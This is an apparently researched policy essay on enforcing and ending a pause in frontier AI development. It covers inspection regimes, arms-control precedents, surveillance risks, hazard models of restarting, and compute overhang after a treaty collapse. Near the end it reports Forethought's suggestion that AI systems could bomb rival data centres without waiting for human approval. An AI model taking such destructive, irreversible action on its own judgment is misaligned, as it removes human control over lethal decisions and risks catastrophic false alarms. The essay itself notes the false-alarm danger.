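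Changing the assumed danger of a race has an especially large effect. If a race carried the 80% risk of catastrophe assumed in Gan's main scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would become credible only in month 6.1, once safety research had made a race less deadly. Cooperation would then hold only until month 10.4.

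The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. If compute grows and nothing else changes, a fixed level of inspection becomes less adequate over time. Better algorithms have a similar effect because they let a cheat use fewer chips. The draft treaty allows its governing council to cap chip production, partly to stop countries from stockpiling enough chips to break out quickly. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that near-term research and policy could reduce the costs and security concerns of verification. In Gan's model, lower costs would make an agreement last longer.

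Deterrence in this model is fairly weak even when it succeeds. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter a government with the assumed payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

### Inspections that stopped, changed or stayed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles indefinitely but, as the draft treaty's commentary explains, allowed intrusive inspections for only 13 years. At some factories, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. The inspections covered declared sites, so it is unclear whether extending them would have caught the violation.

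The inspections in Iraq ended far less smoothly. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Its inspectors left in December 1998, after repeated disputes over access and just before American and British bombing. A successor body spent less than four months in the country before the 2003 invasion. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned stockpiles in the early 1990s, but the inspections had broken down before anyone trusted their results. The Security Council did not formally end the successor's mandate until 2007, four years after its job had ended.

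Export controls lasted longer. From about 1950, Western governments used a committee called COCOM to keep strategic goods, including semiconductors, from communist countries. They dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, but kept many of the controls in national law. In 1996 they and other governments, including Russia's, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which still maintains shared lists of sensitive goods. Wassenaar is looser because each government decides for itself what to export, whereas COCOM's members could block one another's exports.

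The test-ban organisation in Vienna has survived without a treaty in force. Countries set it up in 1996 to prepare for a ban on all nuclear explosions, but several countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, including the United States and China, have never done so. The organisation runs about 300 monitoring stations. They detected North Korea's nuclear tests and supply data for tsunami warnings, which gives governments another reason to pay for them. The organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

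In all four cases, the right to enter another country's sites either lapsed or never began, while remote sensors and lists of controlled goods lasted. Four famous cases cannot establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because foreign inspectors need the consent of the country they inspect, and most governments would prefer them to leave. Sensors and lists cause less offence, and people find other uses for them.

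### Whether emergency powers shrink back

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that governments gain powers during emergencies and give up only some of them afterwards, so each crisis leaves the state more powerful than it would otherwise have been. He compared this effect to a ratchet and drew his evidence from American history, mainly the two world wars and the Depression.

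Government spending gives the claim only weak support. US federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but by 1948 it was back to about 11%. Rationing and most price controls ended within two years of the war's end. Spending grew again later, largely because of the Cold War, so it is hard to say how much of that growth was due to the earlier war.

Higgs thought that spending was a poor measure because the more important changes are in legal authority and in what people accept as normal. He has better evidence for those changes. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use in the First World War, and in 1933 President Roosevelt relied on it to close the country's banks in peacetime. Employers began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 and still do. Withholding might have come eventually without the war, but the bank closure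 shows that a president can use an existing law for a purpose Congress never intended.

His claim is therefore plausible for some powers and wrong for others, and it fits domestic powers better than international inspections. A government needs no foreign consent to monitor its own citizens, and the officials who do the monitoring have reasons to continue. After a pause, the United States and China might soon end the inspections of each other's data centres that had made a joint pause possible. Each government might still keep its access to computers at home, which is the part of the regime that most threatens people's privacy.

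### What would remain after repeal

Governments could dismantle most of the formal regime within months. A legislature can repeal a law, an agency can reassign its staff, and access rights end with the treaty that granted them. Some officials would probably lobby to keep their jobs, but a government could still close the inspectorate if it wanted to.

Features inside chips would last longer. The authority issuing offline licences could end the system by giving every chip an unlimited licence, but a limit built permanently into the circuits would stay until the chip wore out. If factories stopped making such chips, the existing ones would soon be a small share of the total. But manufacturers might keep making them if governments wanted the same feature to enforce export controls.

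Licences that expire could also prolong a pause by accident. A chip stops working if the licensing authority fails to renew its licence, so a deadlock between governments could extend the pause even after the treaty itself had lapsed. Temporary laws do not carry this risk, because the restriction ends if the legislature fails to renew it. To prevent an accidental extension, the parties could prepare final licences at the start and arrange for their release on the day the agreement ends.

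Collected information is even harder to remove. Inspectors would know where the chips were, who worked on AI and perhaps what customers had asked a model to do. As with published model weights, outsiders could not confirm that a government had deleted every copy. The precedent would also remain after the monitoring law was repealed. Once courts had accepted the monitoring of private data centres and companies had installed the equipment, a later government would find it much easier to restart it.

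### Lasting surveillance or the ability to pause again

The critic of Plan A fears that its monitoring would reach almost everything people did. Under the plan, governments could tap the connections in data centres and read the traffic as plain text. By the 2030s, people might use AI for nearly all their work, including running a business or a political campaign. The plan reserves some compute for services that keep no record of what customers write, but its limits would allow up to 100,000 H100-equivalents for fully private use and up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without that protection. The critic adds that the privacy rules could be dropped while the rest of the plan stayed in place, because each country would watch closely for secret training by the other, but neither would have much reason to enforce the privacy of the other's citizens.

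The author who replied said that Plan A would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. The draft treaty's authors accept that governments could abuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, but think unrestricted development carries a much greater risk of tyranny because one to ten people might control superintelligence. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

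That is a good argument for monitoring during the danger, but a weaker one for monitoring afterwards. The best reason to keep some of the regime is that governments might need to pause again. The AI Futures Project worries that governments that pause unprepared might have to shut down most chips first. An up-to-date register of chips would make that less likely.

Suppose that keeping the register costs c a year, that a new pause becomes necessary with probability p each year, and that the register would then avoid a loss of L. It is worth keeping if

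pL > c

With a made-up probability of 2% and an avoided loss of $500 billion, the register would be worth up to $10 billion a year. But c has to include harm to privacy and the chance of abuse, as well as salaries.

Monitoring measures differ in how useful they are relative to how much they intrude. A register of large clusters would save a great deal of time in a second pause and reveals little about ordinary people. Reading what customers write is far more intrusive, and old messages would be almost useless for stopping a future training run. A sensible compromise would be to keep the register and trained inspectors, but end access to the content of people's work as soon as the pause is over.

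### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or treaty on a set date unless someone renews it. These clauses have a mixed record of ending laws on schedule. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 for six months, kept it going in successive versions for more than 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent law. The US Congress set an end date of 2005 for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, but later made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. By contrast, the federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004, after ten years.

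Treaties vary in the same way. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The two countries used it, but as Finke notes, Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired. An end date therefore guarantees a decision, but the regime may end before that date or continue after it.

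Secrecy makes a sunset clause much less useful, because the public cannot debate whether to renew rules it has not seen. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a secret licensing system for frontier models that the Trump administration had built up over a few months. A sunset clause would also work better if legislators had to vote separately on renewing each power, so that they could keep the chip register without keeping access to customers' messages.

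Short terms can keep an agreement from collapsing early as well as from becoming permanent. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to catch up, so an 11-month pause would end before it could take the lead, even without inspections. This would require the leader to be able to restart at once, and it would not work between equally capable countries. Before agreeing to a second term, each side would need to confirm that the other had complied, since a secret programme would already be most of the way to the frontier.

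The main drawback of a fixed term is still that it ends whether or not the danger has passed. Finke adds that it would give opponents a date to focus their lobbying on, and that developers who were sure the parties would not renew the agreement could spend its last months preparing to expand.

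## How suddenly development would restart

Developers who know when a pause will end can have their chips installed, their data ready and their code tested by that day. The restart could then be abrupt, with capability rising much faster from a given level than it would have without a pause. An abrupt restart might be a fast return to the old trend, a rise above that trend, or a race among developers who can all start training at the same moment.

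Suppose a capability score is rising by 10 points a year when a one-year pause holds it at 100. Without the pause, it would have reached 120 after two years. If developers gain 20 points in the year after the pause, they return to the trend. They are moving at twice the old pace, but AI is never more capable than it would have been without the pause. If they gain 30 points, the score reaches 130 a year earlier than it would have, and the pause has left people with less time to prepare.

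In Gan's model, development can return towards the trend but not rise above it, because compute grows at the same rate whether or not developers pause. To rise above it, the pause would have to lead to chips or methods that would not otherwise have existed by then, perhaps because developers bought extra compute to make up for lost time. A pause would probably slow the growth of both chips and methods, so a rise above the trend seems the least likely of the three outcomes.

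A race can leave the world worse off even if capability stays below the trend. A developer that is six months ahead can spend two months testing a model and keep its lead. If its rivals catch up during the pause, those two months would put it behind. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let other companies and countries catch up so that nobody dominates. Forethought, a research group, points out that more projects would then have the compute and methods for a dangerous acceleration, and any project that suspected another of secretly starting one would be tempted to go first.

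By these measures, a fast return to the trend does no harm, but they don't account for the speed of the return, which could itself be dangerous.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes risks that build up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation, such as asteroid strikes, from risks that come from a single event, such as the creation of superintelligence. Gan applies this distinction, which comes from Bostrom, to each stage of AI development. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability, measured per month because a model that runs for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, measured per unit of capability gained.

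Let h be the state hazard at some level of capability, k the step hazard and v the speed of progress. Leaving out safety research, the danger per month is h + kv. Each unit of capability takes 1/v months, so the danger per unit is

h/v + k

In this model, a faster climb is safer because developers spend less time at each level, which reduces the state hazard without changing the step hazard. The cumulative hazard H is the total over the whole climb, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

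Gan tests a 12-month pause in the least favourable case, where safety research achieves nothing. If the pause comes at the start, when AI has just become able to automate software engineering, the developer spends 12 extra months with its weakest model. Its compute quadruples in that time, so the remaining development takes about 11 months instead of 18. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster development afterwards removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

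A later pause holds development at a more dangerous level. Gan's equations give the following results for a 12-month pause.

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard added by waiting | Hazard removed by the faster climb | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70% |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 83% |

The two effects cancel out if the pause starts in month 12.8, when capability is only about a third of the way to top-expert level. An earlier pause lowers the risk and a later one raises it.

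This depends on state hazard rising steeply with capability. If the hazard were the same at every capability level, even a pause at the start would raise the risk, because the whole period would last five months longer. Useful safety research makes later pauses worthwhile too. In a version of the model without faster catch-up, moving research compute to safety during a pause lowers the risk if the pause starts before month 16.7 and safety research works as well as Gan's main scenario assumes.

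### If danger rises faster than speed

Gan assumes that the monthly danger from advancing is proportional to speed, so going twice as fast doubles that danger but halves the time it lasts. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, similarly argue that accelerating technology can lower the total risk, partly because society spends less time at each level of technology. According to the abstract of a newer version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

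They also consider the case where danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that faster growth then increases the risk from new steps. The safest speed may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

If the monthly danger from advancing is kv^β instead of kv, the danger per unit of capability is kv^(β−1). When β is 2, doubling the speed v doubles the danger per unit of capability.

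If β is 2 and the climb without a pause is as dangerous as before, Gan's pause at the start adds about 0.29 to the step hazard, more than the 0.17 it otherwise saves. The probability of catastrophe therefore rises from 75% to about 78%. The pause breaks even when β is about 1.6. Nobody has measured β, but there are good reasons to think it is above 1. If a team needs four weeks to find the flaws in a model and a new model arrives every two weeks, developers will build on models that the team has not finished testing.

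If β is above 1, pausing and then catching up quickly is more dangerous than developing steadily and reaching the same level on the same date. Suppose developers have two years to gain 10 points. With β at 2, gaining 5 points each year gives a total step hazard of 2 × 5²k = 50k. Pausing for the first year and gaining all 10 points in the second gives 10²k = 100k, which is twice as much.

That is an argument for a slowdown or a gradual exit, but going slowly has dangers too. Gan examines a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of compute throughout the climb, which then takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer at every level.

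### Ways to end a pause on purpose

If a pause ends as planned, inspectors are still in the data centres and governments can still decide how much compute developers may use. Governments can therefore control how fast development restarts, as long as they choose rules they can enforce.

| How the pause ends | Effect on the restart | Who must enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Developers prepare and start together | Inspectors, until that date | The date arrives while the danger remains |
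| When developers meet a safety condition | They start at different times if each must pass separately | Independent assessors | The condition is too easy, or nobody can meet it |
| With stepwise rises in permitted compute | Surplus compute comes into use gradually | Inspectors who can tell training from other uses | New methods make each step larger than intended |
| With minimum shares for customers and safety | Most of the surplus stays out of capability research | Auditors with access to company records | Companies disguise research, or total compute outgrows the shares |
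| With a speed limit in place of a halt | There is no single day when everyone restarts | A regulator that can measure capability and revise the limit | A sudden repeal frees the compute that the limit held back |

A fixed date is the easiest to administer but gives developers the most encouragement to restart at the same time. An international agreement could reduce this problem by giving developers different dates, though whoever went last would object.

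A safety condition makes the restart date harder to predict, so developers have less reason to gather their chips for a particular day. But it needs competent, independent assessors. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit on each company's monthly risk would work much like a continuing safety condition. The group warns that companies would press assessors to call their systems safe, and that a malicious government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute are less precise but harder to abuse.

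Governments can avoid most of the initial jump by raising the limit on research compute in steps. After a one-year pause in which compute quadrupled, developers who immediately devoted their usual share of compute to research would do research twice as fast as before. Governments could instead cap research compute at its pre-pause level and raise the cap by 41% every three months. Research compute would then double every six months, as it did before the pause, and with Gan's research elasticity each step would speed up research by only 19%. The first step could still be too large if methods had improved during the pause.

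The AI Futures Project itself favors minimum shares as the way to end a pause in one country. It describes a full halt as a stopgap until governments can set up rules that let training resume. Its example leaves 5% of compute for making models more capable, compared with 50% in Gan's full-speed scenario. After the same one-year pause, developers would have 40% as much research compute as when they stopped, and research would go about 63% as fast. Research would regain its old speed once total compute reached ten times its original level, about 20 months after the pause began.

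Limiting research to a fixed share of compute therefore restrains it less as total compute grows. After a three-year pause with compute doubling every nine months, research would go about 1.3 times as fast as before even with a 5% share, though this is still far slower than the four times it would reach with its usual share. Auditors would also have to watch for evasion. The AI Futures Project worries that a company might serve an outside customer that used the company's models to generate training data and then sold the data back. It suggests banning companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

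A speed limit avoids the restart because development never stops for everyone at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that their results hold when waiting gives people time to reduce a technology's harms as well as learn about them. Their regulator always has reason to keep the limit in place, so an abrupt repeal is less likely. But if the limit left a lot of compute unused for years and a new government abolished it, developers would have as large a compute surplus as after a pause.

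For a short national pause, minimum shares look like the best of these exits, because auditors can check them fairly quickly and they remove most of the sudden acceleration. After a long international pause, governments would also need to tighten the shares as compute grew, or limit total research compute.

### If the agreement collapses

All these exits depend on inspectors and regulators who can still do their jobs. A collapse could remove them on the first day and leave developers with all the compute they had accumulated. The parties might also restart at different times, and one could have prepared in secret, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961.

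The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute, which it calls "dry tinder", could lead to a very fast takeoff, a rapid climb to far more capable AI, when an international agreement dissolves. Kokotajlo gives an example in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. If developers were a year away from superintelligence when they made a deal in 2029, the extra compute might bring them within a month of it by 2033. The group worries less about this after a national pause, which would be too short for as much compute to accumulate.

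Forethought estimates that progress would accelerate 25-fold after a collapse in 2033 and about 600-fold after one in 2040. It relies on two assumptions by the AI Futures Project, that compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes progress five times as fast. With Gan's elasticity, the same growth would make research only 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040. One reader of Forethought's post on LessWrong objected that compute cannot remove every delay, since more chips will not make a week-long experiment give its result on the first day. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of progress could fit into a day, but even a tenfold acceleration would leave governments very little time to react.

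If the deal collapsed in 2033, superintelligence would still arrive later than it does without a deal in the Plan A scenario, which is in 2030. The restart would therefore bring development back towards its old trend. But if β were 2, progress 25 times as fast would make each step 25 times as dangerous. Forethought thinks this would hardly matter if racing without a deal already carried a 99% risk of extinction, but that it could make things much worse if that risk was 10%.

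The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction to remove the surplus after a collapse. Each government could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal, returning both to roughly the compute they had before it. New chips could need regular codes from the rival government to keep working. The United States could also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China could build its new ones in Canada. The data centres would then be within the rival's reach but far from their owner's cities, so an attack would be less likely to start a world war. Kokotajlo expects the data centre staff would destroy the chips before letting the other side capture them.

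Forethought describes several ways the plan could fail. If inspectors took days to notice a violation, the cheat might already have finished or copied its new models to another site. It might also have disabled the shutdown codes or sent troops to defend its data centres. The rival would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly. By the scenario's 2030s, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

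Even a government that could do all this might decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects retaliation if it strikes first. If a pause were enforced by destroying compute, a country that caught another cheating would have to strike first, and the same fear of retaliation would discourage it. The threat would also become less believable as AI became a larger part of the economy, while the surplus that made the threat necessary kept growing.

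Kokotajlo accepts that governments might not carry out the threat. He imagines a scenario in which a new American president favours AI and companies say they have found a safe route to superintelligence. Other governments have doubts but let the Americans go ahead because they are not frightened enough to wreck the world economy. He thinks this would still be a massive improvement on the present course, because people would have had several years to study the systems and criticise the companies' safety arguments. This reasoning supports making some agreement, but not necessarily one that lets so much compute accumulate.

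Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems might bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's computing power.

Forethought's main alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories but let developers slowly improve their methods. If the ban collapsed, developers could use better methods at once but would need time to build more chips, so they could not accelerate as much. Kokotajlo says he would be happy with this variant, but gives several reasons for preferring to let compute grow. Governments cannot make people forget an algorithm. New kinds of AI may break existing safety methods more easily than larger numbers of familiar systems would. Plentiful compute would also let developers use designs that were safer but needed ten times as much of it.

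Forethought replies that restricting chips first preserves option value. Governments can allow more chips later, although building them takes time, but they will find it very hard to destroy chips that already exist. Forethought leans towards restricting chips first but is unsure which approach is safer overall, partly because secret projects could steal the improved methods. If the aim is to prevent a sudden restart after a collapse, restricting chips has a clear advantage over destroying them, because it still works if no government is willing to act on the day the agreement fails.
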